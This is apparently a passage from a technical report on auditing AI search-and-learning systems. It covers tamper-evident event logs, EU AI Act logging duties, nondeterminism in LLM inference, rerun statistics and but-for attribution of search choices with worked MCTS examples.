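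The design has three layers. Small add-ons to the training and serving software produce the events, an append-only store chains them together, and auditors use a set of tools to verify, filter and export them. A Python library demonstrates the idea with SHA-256 and a few lines of code in a training script.

The library would need extending for a system that searches and learns. It records training settings, checkpoints and evaluation results, but has no event type for a search choice. Each event carries a model identifier, which would have to change after every update so that all 25,600 attempts didn't appear to come from one model. The serving add-on stores hashes of prompts and answers, with at most a short preview. An auditor could use a hash to check a saved copy of a text, but not to recover a lost one.

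### What an intact chain cannot show

An anchored chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the anchoring, but it can't show that every event was logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because a call that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the numbering.

The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when written. If a faulty evaluator gives a broken sorting routine a score of 0.95, the chain preserves that score. An attacker who takes control of the machine can also write false entries from then on, and they will link together correctly, just as true ones do.

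An operator can also do twelve runs, each with an intact chain, and show the auditor only the best. The remedy is to send the auditor each run's opening entry, with its settings, seeds and budget, before the run starts. The auditor then knows how many of the declared runs began and can ask about any missing from the reports.

### Checking for missing events

The easiest check is to see whether the log's totals agree. Fifty updates with 512 attempts each should give 25,600 model calls, and every call should lead to an evaluation or to a recorded reason for not having one. This catches accidental errors, but a careful forger can make the totals agree.

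A stronger check compares the log with records that someone else keeps. Suppose an outside company runs the model and bills for each call. The log shows 25,600 calls and the bill shows 26,112. The difference of 512 is exactly one batch, which suggests that the log is missing a whole batch. The extra calls could also be retries after network failures, and token counts help distinguish the two cases. A full batch would add about 8.2 million generated tokens, at an average of 16,000 per call, while calls that failed immediately would add almost none. The comparison works best if each run has its own billing account and the log includes failed calls.

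Operators who run the model on their own machines have no such bill. The nearest substitute is the computing cluster's record of processor hours, preferably from a department outside the research team. This record is better for detecting an undeclared run than a missing batch, because one batch is only 2 per cent of a run and ordinary variation in the length of answers could hide a difference that small.

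An auditor can also send a few test calls through the system at unannounced times and later check that they appear in the log. This tests whether the recorder works, but not whether the operator has another route that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest closing that route with secure hardware that can prove to an outsider which recording software it is running, but they have not built this.

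Software design can prevent some gaps in the record. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which a single component controls all changes to the shared state. The component writes exactly one log entry for each proposal it accepts or rejects, and the entry for a rejection includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. In a search system, the process that manages the archive could fill this role, which would also preserve the rejected candidates. Sterling proves the logging property for a formal model and warns that real software has bugs. The guarantee also covers only submitted proposals, so a component that calls a language model, discards the answer and proposes nothing leaves no entry.

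### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has logging rules for high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and systems that form part of certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system that searches for better mathematical bounds would not normally qualify, but a system with the same design would if it ranked job applicants.

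The duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, as a design requirement | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose warrants, and at least six months |
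| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial regulation requires. The Act's ten-year period applies to technical documentation, not logs.

Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum contents. According to the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, these systems' logs must include the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match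 and the people who verified the result.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, keeps the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 but delays their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning update counts as a change of design, though the word "design" suggests that routine updates do not.

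The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products where other EU product law protects people at least as well. It moves machinery to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

#### Would a lawful log support attribution?

A log that satisfies Article 12 probably isn't enough by itself to explain a decision. Suppose a hiring system uses a language model to propose rankings of applicants, a search to refine them and a learned evaluator to score them. A log with the time, the input, the system version, the final ranking, any warnings and any human corrections could plausibly serve all three purposes in Article 12. But it wouldn't show whether an applicant came last because the model never proposed a better ranking or because the evaluator scored one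 badly. To determine that, the log would also need the rejected rankings and the search statistics (Q, P and n), which the Act does not mention.

Article 12 asks for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could read this more strictly and argue that it requires a record of weight versions, because nobody can spot a substantial modification in a learning system without one. That record would identify the checkpoint behind a ranking but wouldn't explain the search's choices. Much of the detail needed for attribution looks too minor for a compliance log. Ojewale and colleagues write of deployment records that "the goal is not to preserve every low-level knob". But in the sorting example, one such knob, the range factor, determined whether the search expanded A or D.

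A checkpoint is not an automatic log in the ordinary sense, so a provider could keep its logs for six months and delete the weights after a week. The deployer may also hold the inputs and outputs while the provider holds the search record. If another company supplies the language model, the token probabilities may be available only from that company. The European Union's Omnibus requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and makes breaches subject to fines. A provider that wants token probabilities should ask for them in that agreement, since compliance alone may not require them.

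### The logging standard and the Singapore Consensus

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. That month, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left. In early September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed a final draft. The standard may have been published since, so it is worth checking ISO's catalogue before citing it.

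The European versions are further behind. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of 24970. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at the public comment stage when Smith wrote. The EU cited late standards as one of its reasons for the Omnibus.

The Singapore Consensus recommends more detailed records than the Act requires, but it has no legal force. Its 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability among ten principles. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers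 should protect the logs against tampering and use them to respond to incidents.

Rejected plans are the part most useful for attribution. In a search system, these are the candidates that the search passed over. A developer who follows the principle would have reason to keep them all, but the principle does not cover the numbers behind each rejection. Under another of the ten principles, model developers should signal material changes such as fine-tuning so that the agent's credentials can be reviewed. Stopping for each review would be impractical for a system that updates its weights 50 times in a run, but the system could log a hash of each new checkpoint.

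Bindschaedler and colleagues take the opposite view and leave reasoning traces out of their recorder, because the format varies between models, the text raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some model providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Recording the proposed action may be enough for an agent that books flights. But when a system trains on its own output, the reasoning is part of the data behind the next update, and an auditor needs it to check what the model learned from. For these systems, it is better to record the reasoning and restrict who can read it.

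### Who may read the record

A complete log of the hiring system would contain applicants' CVs, the company's prompts and possibly the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attack. Under Article 21 of the Act, a competent authority can demand the automatic logs from a provider if it gives reasons. The European Union's Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights get information through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. Neither rule gives a rejected applicant direct access to the logs, but data protection law may give access to the personal data in them.

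Privacy law can also require an operator to erase personal data, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this conflict by chaining only hashes and encrypting the content separately. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Because the keys for all events in a batch are derived from one batch key, the operator also has to destroy or replace that key, after preserving access to the events that should be kept. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that whether this counts as erasure under EU law depends on the circumstances. Someone could also recover short, predictable content, such as a name, by hashing likely names until one matches the stored hash. Adding a random number to the content before hashing prevents this.

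To protect trade secrets, Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company publish a signed reference to each log entry, with version numbers and hashes but not the content. If a dispute arises, an auditor with access to the original entry can confirm that it matches the reference. They also suggest logging every export of the records to show who has read what. To run and test a checkpoint, an auditor still needs access to the weights, perhaps on the company's premises.

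Separate keys let an operator open three events out of a thousand and keep the rest sealed. That works for a dispute over a single action, but attribution requires more records. An auditor needs the records of A, B and C from the same moment to check why the search picked D, and all 512 attempts in the batch to check an update. The auditor should also choose which events to open, because an operator could leave out the embarrassing ones.

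## Running a recorded decision again

An intact log of the sorting run shows that the proposer read version A and wrote version C, which scored 0.60. To learn more, an auditor has to run something again, and what to run depends on the question the auditor wants to answer.

*Reading back* means running the search rule on the stored outputs and scores without calling the model. It tests whether the system's choices follow from its records. In the sorting run, the main-text formula picks D, so if the log showed that the system expanded A next, the likely cause would be the range factor or a fault. Reading back takes almost no compute and still works years later, but it doesn't check whether the stored outputs are what the model actually produced.

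*Exact reproduction* means running the model again with the same weights, prompt, random numbers and software, and expecting the same text token for token. It tests whether that checkpoint wrote C. If a person had written C and pasted it into the log, the rerun would almost certainly produce different text.

*Resampling* means sending the same prompt to the same checkpoint many times, with new random numbers, to estimate how likely a result like C was. If nine in ten new attempts reach 0.60, the prompt and the model made success likely, whereas a rate of one in a thousand would mean C was lucky. Either rate is consistent with an accurate log.

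An auditor can also change one component on purpose during a replay, and the next section describes how to attribute a choice this way. The method only works if the auditor knows how much the result varies between replays when nothing changes.

### Random numbers and rounding

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the sampler uses a random number to pick one. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. One seed for the whole run is not enough on a server that handles many requests at once, because a request that arrives a moment later may draw different numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by tying the random numbers to the request. SGLang, an open-source server for language models, also accepts a seed with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The log should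 store each request's seed with the model call.

SGLang's *deterministic inference* guide gives the default seed as 42. An auditor who reruns a prompt ten times in deterministic mode without setting seeds will get the same answer each time, and may wrongly conclude that the result was certain.

Even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most probable token, the text can vary between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add up thousands of products for each token. The order of addition depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

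Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect over 1,000 runs of a Qwen model at temperature 0, all with the same request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The same matrix multiplication, repeated on its own, gives the same bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the differences come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

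One changed token usually changes nearly everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of GPUs also change answers, and that the effect is largest in reasoning models. An attempt in TTT-Discover averages perhaps 16,000 tokens, so trying to reproduce one exactly on ordinary kernels would probably fail.

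### What exact reproduction costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the load. The open-source servers SGLang and vLLM both offer them as an option. Zhao and colleagues avoid most batch-invariant kernels by processing each prompt alone and then filling every later batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so the fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recompute it in fixed-size windows and discard everything from the first mismatch on. Only requests that need exact reproduction go through this check. *EigenAI* (2026) describes purpose-built deterministic kernels for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

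| Measured by | Method | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, 1,000 short answers | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, with one of 11 requests needing it | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels, one generation step for 32 requests | 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
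| Zhao and colleagues | Padding to a fixed size, same step | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| *EigenAI* | Purpose-built kernels | about 1.8% more latency |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The two largest slowdowns for batch-invariant kernels also come from papers that propose a replacement for them. Padding was slower than the kernels it replaces when there was a single active request and the batch was padded beyond 64. If the $500 cost of a TTT-Discover run rose in proportion to running time, a 34 per cent slowdown would add about $170.

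The operator has to decide whether to accept the overhead of deterministic kernels before the original run. If that run used ordinary kernels, switching afterwards will not reproduce its text, because the rounding depended on batches that nobody recorded. The auditor can then only compare recomputed token probabilities with the logged ones.

Even the deterministic modes may not make those probabilities agree exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares models' raw outputs bit by bit under different conditions. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, a Llama model's outputs matched in all 784 comparisons, while a small Gemma model's outputs matched in 209 with the same attention kernel. Another test closely resembles the auditor's check. It compares the values computed while the model was writing with those computed from the finished text, and the Gemma model matched in 5 of 384 cases.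 A mismatch may be as small as one bit and need not be a bug, so an auditor should first measure the model's normal discrepancy and set the tolerance accordingly.

Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, produced matching output in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a computer-checked proof supports the result under stated assumptions. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than vLLM's default. It runs on a single GPU and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, such as TTT-Discover's gpt-oss-120b, which send each token through only some of their parts. CoRun handles these models, and Zhao and colleagues also give a proof. Their test compared at most eight tokens per answer, but it required the probabilities to match exactly, which is stricter than comparing text alone.

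Neither system guarantees the same result on a different type of GPU or with different kernel versions or number formats. The audit trail therefore has to record the GPU type, kernel versions, number formats and how many GPUs shared the model. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes kernels whose results don't depend on how the model is split across GPUs.

If a system learns and its operator has not saved every checkpoint, rerunning a decision also requires repeating the updates exactly. slime's *Reproducibility* page gives settings for repeating a reinforcement-learning run bit for bit, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model as an example. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the generating and training software computed identical probabilities, which removes the discrepancy that TTT-Discover has to correct for. Both models are much smaller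 than gpt-oss-120b, so an operator of a large run should still save the checkpoints.

### Parallel workers, clocks and noisy scores

The search can vary with the order in which results arrive, even if the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose the sorting system counts an expansion only when its result arrives, and a second worker requests a task just before D's score comes in. The archive then holds only A, B and C. With T = 1, the main-text formula gives C the highest score, 1.307, so the worker expands C. If it had requested the task just after D's score arrived, it would have expanded D. An auditor can replay such a run by feeding the stored results to a single copy of the search rule in the order of their event numbers. An operator can keep new runs from depending on arrival order by making the workers wait for a complete batch, as TTT-Discover does, though this leaves some processors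 idle.

A time limit makes the result depend on the speed of the machine. A game program with five seconds per move might complete 1,600 passes on an idle computer and 1,400 on a busy one. If the system logs the number of passes, an auditor can replay the decision with that number instead of the clock. The same problem affects programs under evaluation. A simulated-annealing program with a ten-minute limit will try fewer solutions on slower hardware. On a mathematical problem, the auditor can avoid this by scoring the stored list of numbers instead of rerunning the program.

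Running times are inherently noisy. Suppose single timings of a sorting routine scatter by 2 per cent (one standard deviation) and two versions differ by 1 per cent. With k timings of each version, the standard error of the difference is 2% × √(2/k). With three timings of each, the error is 1.6 per cent, which is larger than the difference. Reducing it to 0.5 per cent takes 32 timings of each. The auditor should alternate between the versions on one machine, so that a temporary slowdown affects both. A judge model used as the evaluator needs the same controls on seeds and kernels as the proposer.

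### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot choose its kernels or see how busy the server is. Zhao and colleagues cite tests by Atıl and colleagues in which the best and worst possible task scores across repeated runs differed by up to 70 per cent, even though the settings should have fixed the output. The provider may also change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it.

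After a provider withdraws a model, an auditor can still read the stored outputs but can no longer reproduce or resample them. Samples from the successor model only show how the successor behaves. While the original model is available, the operator can log whatever version identifier the provider returns and send each prompt in a fixed test set many times a day. A lasting shift in the distribution of answers suggests that the model has changed, but a single different answer is weak evidence of a change. If a later audit is likely to need exact reproduction, the operator should choose a model whose weights it can keep.

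### EvoTrace and EvoReplay

Pelleriti and colleagues have published the most detailed replay study of systems that search over programs. Their EvoTrace dataset contains 121 runs covering six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, and produced 10,672 programs from 18,400 model calls. A companion package, EvoReplay, reruns selected points in those runs. The schema has six record types.

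| Record | Contents | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Task, framework, model settings, starting program, budget | Finds comparable runs |
| Candidate | Full source code, iteration, parents, validity, score | Allows rescoring or retuning |
| Evaluation | Output, error messages, timings, task measures | Separates crashes from low scores |
| Edge | Link from parent to child, with the type of operation | Shows where code first appeared |
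| Context | Exact prompt, retrieved examples, summaries | Allows resampling |
| Replay environment | Evaluator command, dependencies, time limits, hardware assumptions | Runs the evaluator again |

The researchers excluded traces they could not rerun against their original evaluators, so ordinary logs will be harder to replay than the ones they studied.

#### Rerunning 36 breakthroughs

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that their paper describes as new best results and sent each program's original prompt to a model ten times. The median share of reruns that produced a program the evaluator accepted was 100%, and the median share that matched the original program byte for byte was 0%. The median rerun score was 76% of the original.

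The researchers conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 0.76 does not establish this, because it compares total scores and not gains. In the sorting run, C improved on its parent A from 0.50 to 0.60. A rerun that recovered 0.76 of C's score would reach 0.456, which is worse than A. A better measure is the share of the improvement that the rerun recovers:

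(rerun − parent) / (original − parent) = (0.456 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = −0.44

Selection also lowers the ratio, because a program becomes the new best partly through luck. Fresh attempts from the same prompt will tend to score lower even if the system hasn't changed.

The individual cases vary widely. Reruns of one circle-packing program scored about the same as the original, but only half of the reruns of another passed the evaluator. On a geometry problem, the reruns beat the original by 11 per cent, but the original is labelled "regress", which suggests that it was a step backwards. Another case is labelled "neutral", so the 36 cases may not all be breakthroughs. According to one description of the method, some reruns also used a substitute model, and the medians do not separate those from the rest.

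#### Code that comes back

Reading back the stored programs, which needed no model calls, showed that in the median run about 30 per cent of the lines added during the search had been removed earlier from the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, an annealing constant changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and returned to 0.99992 within five iterations. The search later dropped and restored that value again.

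The main text describes the returning lines as byte-identical, but an appendix says the 30 per cent figure also includes lines with changed numbers and lines where only comments or spacing changed. The rate of exact returns is therefore probably lower. An auditor should search the whole lineage before crediting an idea to the step that added it, because that step may have restored something tried twenty iterations earlier.

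#### Tuning instead of searching

EvoReplay can also keep a program's structure fixed and vary only its numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model choose up to eight constants in each, such as step sizes and cooling rates. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next values to test, then tried 24 settings per program. The best setting scored higher than the original program in 22 cases, the same in 8 and lower in 6.

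For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned version with the best program from the whole run. The tuned version scored at least as well in 13 cases, with a median difference of 0.025. In the most extreme case, the run ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886. On these mathematical problems, an optimiser that needs little compute could therefore have done much of the work of the late search, although the search had produced the programs that the optimiser tuned.

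#### Scoring the winners on new tests

For the programming contests, the researchers rescored the successive best programs from 30 runs on the contests' private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. According to the text, two of the four frameworks got worse on the private tests in at least 30 per cent of their runs, but by the paper's own counts (3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6), three did. Rerunning the original evaluator would have repeated the public scores and so missed all of these failures.

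### What ten reruns can establish

If each rerun has a probability p of matching the original, and the reruns are independent, the chance of no match in ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If none of ten attempts matches the recorded program, the true match rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent bound). A program that the model would write once in every five attempts could therefore be absent from all ten.

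| Reruns, none matching | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For 30 reruns or more, dividing 3 by the number of reruns gives nearly the same bound. Similarly, ten matches in ten reruns still allow a true rate as low as 74 per cent. A result of five in ten, like that of the circle-packing program that passed the evaluator half the time, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent (a two-sided 95 per cent interval).

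A median match rate of 0.00 over 36 programs means that at least 19 of them had no match in ten reruns. For each of those 19, the upper bound on the match rate is 26 per cent. Pooling their 190 reruns would give a much lower bound, but it would apply to the average match rate across those programs, not to any one of them.

Comparing two conditions takes more reruns. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about 42 reruns under each condition. Single attempts are affordable to rerun. In a TTT-Discover run, each attempt costs about 2 cents, including training, so even 299 reruns would cost about $6.

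### Choosing what to freeze and what to resample

1. Write down the question, and decide what will count as the same outcome before rerunning anything. Identical text suits a question about whether the record is genuine. A question about luck needs a score threshold or a description of the method, such as "uses radix sort".
2. Read back the whole run in its recorded order. If the search rule's choices differ from the logged ones, find out why before paying for any model calls.
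3. Freeze everything that came before the step in question (the archive, the prompt and the checkpoint), and freeze the evaluator as well.
4. To test whether an output is genuine, also freeze the seed, the kernels and the type and number of GPUs. If the original run used ordinary kernels, compare token probabilities within a measured tolerance instead of comparing text.
5. To test for luck, change only the random numbers. Give each rerun its own seed and take the number of reruns from the table above.
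6. If the evaluator is noisy, score the recorded output again alongside the new ones. Otherwise a lucky original timing will look like a better program.
7. Decide where the rerun stops. A single attempt costs cents and tests one step. Continuing to the end of a TTT-Discover run means new searches and new updates, at about $500 each time, and tests how reliable the whole system is.

Resampling has to cover the same unit as the original decision. In the sorting run, that unit is the expansion, because the system keeps the best version from each one. Suppose an auditor resamples the prompt that led to C, and 6 of 60 new attempts reach 0.60. The estimated rate per attempt is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 20 per cent. If an expansion consists of 64 attempts, as in TTT-Discover, the chance that at least one reaches 0.60 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9 per cent. Even at a rate of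 4 per cent, it is 93 per cent. The expansion was therefore very likely to produce a version at least as fast as C, even though C would have been a lucky result for a single attempt.

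## Attributing a single choice to the prior, the evaluator or the search budget

Reruns with new random numbers show how much a result depended on luck, but not which component it depended on. To find out, an auditor has to replace a component and run the choice again. The simplest version is the but-for test, also used by courts, in which the auditor checks whether the program would have chosen differently without that component.

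### Stating the alternative

The test is undefined until the auditor specifies what replaces the component. A natural replacement for the selection weight P is a uniform prior, which gives every candidate the same weight. A natural one for the evaluator is flat values, which give every candidate the same score. A natural one for the search is no search, so the program takes the candidate with the highest prior.

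There are also less drastic alternatives. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes a self-driving planner that can run with a learned prior or a uniform one. The planner can estimate a situation's value from what it learned in training, or by simulating a drive in which the car follows the learned policy, a standard driver model or a constant speed. The evaluator might matter a great deal compared with the constant-speed simulation but hardly at all compared with the driver-model simulation. Both findings would be correct, so a report has to name the alternative along with the result.

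The procedure is short:

1. Fix the list of candidates and write down the outcome in question, for example "A rather than C".
2. State one alternative for each component.
3. Run the choice unchanged and confirm that it matches the log.
4. Replace one component at a time, then several together, and tabulate what the program chooses.

Step 4 is harder in some systems. In AlphaZero, one network supplies both the prior and the values. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026), which searches over designs for multi-agent systems, uses a single "architect" model for both. Swapping the model changes two components at once, so the auditor should overwrite its output instead. In TTT-Discover, P is a rank by reward, so making P uniform tests the ranking, not the language model. To test the language model, the auditor would have to give the search different candidates, which answers a different question.

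### A worked example

Suppose a program has to choose between actions A, B and C. It uses the PUCT formula with √(1+T) and c = 1. Each simulation, or pass of the search, visits one action, and the evaluator returns that action's fixed value. An action's Q is 0 until its first visit and equals the fixed value afterwards. Ties go to the earlier letter. After 20 simulations, the program plays the most visited action.

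| Action | Prior | Value | Visits after 20 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 11 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 9 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |

The program plays A, which has the lowest value of the three. A gets the first seven visits because of its high prior. On the eighth simulation, B's score reaches 0.25 × √8 = 0.707 while A's has dropped to 0.647, so the search visits B. After that, the search roughly alternates between the two. By the last simulation, C's score has reached only 0.05 × √20 = 0.22, which is far too low for a visit.

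The next table shows the altered runs. "Flat" means that every value is 0, the same as the default for an unvisited action.

| What changes | Visits to A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11, 9, 0 | A |
| Uniform prior | 3, 4, 13 | C |
| Flat values | 14, 5, 1 | A |
| No search | none | A |
| Uniform prior and flat values | 7, 7, 6 | A and B tie |
| Uniform prior and no search | none | three-way tie |
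| Flat values and no search | none | A |
| All three | none | three-way tie |

Replacing the prior is the only single change that alters the choice. With a uniform prior, the program tries C on the seventh simulation, gets 0.80 and keeps returning to it. If only the evaluator or only the search is removed, the program still chooses A, because the prior alone already favours A. The auditor can therefore write that the choice of A over C depended on the prior, relative to a uniform one. The ties also show that, once the prior is uniform, only the tie-breaking rule could make the program prefer A.

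The choice of flat value could have affected the result. With a flat value of 0.5 instead of 0, the visits are 15, 5 and 0, because a visited action has an advantage over an unvisited one, which keeps the default Q of 0. The program still plays A, but C loses its only visit.

The evaluator never scored C in the original run, so the log has no value for C, and the rerun with a uniform prior has to call the same version of the evaluator. If the operator has deleted that version, the auditor can show that the search would have tried C but not what would have happened next.

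The final scores can't replace the reruns, because they determine which action the search would visit next but don't explain why A has more visits. After 20 simulations, A's score is 0.667 (0.40 from its value and 0.267 from the exploration bonus) and B's is 0.665 (0.55 and 0.115). *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows why such near-ties are expected. The search tends to equalise the actions' scores over time, because it visits the action with the highest score and each visit shrinks that action's bonus.

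### Settings that also decide the choice

Settings outside the three components could also have changed the result. If the program had called the evaluator once for every action at the start, instead of assuming Q = 0, the visits with the original prior and values would have been 7, 4 and 9, and the program would have played C. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do something similar in TTT-Discover, where an unexpanded solution's Q is its own reward. In the example, the default of 0 is as much a but-for cause of the choice as the prior is.

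The choice also depends on the rule for final selection. If the program played the visited action with the highest value, it would play B after the same 20 simulations. *Dynamic Harness Search* describes both kinds of rule. One version of its system runs the design at the end of the most visited path, and another runs the one with the highest predicted value among the most visited branches. The two rules can also disagree in ordinary games. Kowalski and colleagues show a position from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe in which the program played a move with an estimated 54.04 per cent chance of winning, although another move with fewer visits had an estimate 0.02 per cent higher.

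A choice can have several but-for causes, and the but-for test does not rank them. If an auditor tests three components and attributes the choice to the prior, that finding applies only to those three components.

### Changing only the number of simulations

Longer runs show that the search budget matters, even though no search and 20 simulations both lead to A. Every run in the next table uses the original prior, the original values and the default of 0.

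| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 | A |
| 35 | 17 | 18 | 0 | B |
| 100 | 37 | 63 | 0 | B |
| 136 | 44 | 91 | 1 | B |
| 227 | 44 | 91 | 92 | C |

B first takes the lead after 35 simulations and stays ahead from the 39th until C overtakes it at the 227th. Some of the selections are very close. The 100th simulation goes to A by 0.58919 to 0.58906, so scores logged to three decimals would not be enough to confirm that choice.

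The budget alone thus moves the choice from A to B to C. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the reason in a formula. The visit counts approximate a compromise between high values and closeness to the prior, in which the prior has the weight

λ = c · √N / (K + N)

for N simulations and K actions. In the example, λ is 0.194 after 20 simulations, 0.097 after 100 and 0.066 after 227. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling a large budget about halves the influence of the prior.

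Experiments with trained networks use the same test. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules. Its developers trained one network for Go with 800 simulations per move and another for the video game Ms. Pacman with 50, then ran each with other search budgets. Longer searches helped much more in Go. That result is about average strength, though, and a single move can depend on the budget in either game.

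After 100 simulations, the program plays B, although A has the highest prior and C has the highest value from the evaluator. B wins because it has a better value than A and a better prior than C. Replacing any one component changes the choice. With a uniform prior the program plays C, and with equal values (70, 25 and 5 visits to A, B and C) or no search it plays A. The choice of B depends on the prior, the evaluator and the search together, so it can't be attributed to the prior or the evaluator alone.

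C has no visits until the 136th simulation. Before then, a log entry would show "C: visits 0, Q 0". Unless the log marks that Q as a default, a reader could mistake it for the evaluator's estimate of C, which the evaluator has not yet seen. Once the search tries C, it visits C in every simulation, but C needs another 91 simulations before it has the most visits. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* describes both delays as weaknesses of visit counts: some actions need a large budget before the search samples them even once, and a promising discovery may need many more simulations to show up in the counts.

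A search budget also involves how the simulations are divided, as well as how many there are. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that the way a search divides its budget among the first moves affects which actions it evaluates, and therefore the values it produces. If the made-up program had given each action six simulations before letting the formula assign the last two, it would have found C's value of 0.80 within 18 simulations. Whether a larger budget would have found C is a separate question from whether a different division of the same budget would have, and the second may lead to a fix that needs less compute.

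### Where the but-for test fails

Swapping the values of A and C gives A 0.80 and C 0.40, so the prior and the evaluator now both favour A. The outcome in question is that A gets more visits than any other action.

| What changes | Visits to A, B, C | Does A win outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18, 2, 0 | yes |
| Uniform prior | 14, 4, 2 | yes |
| Flat values | 14, 5, 1 | yes |
| Both | 7, 7, 6 | no |

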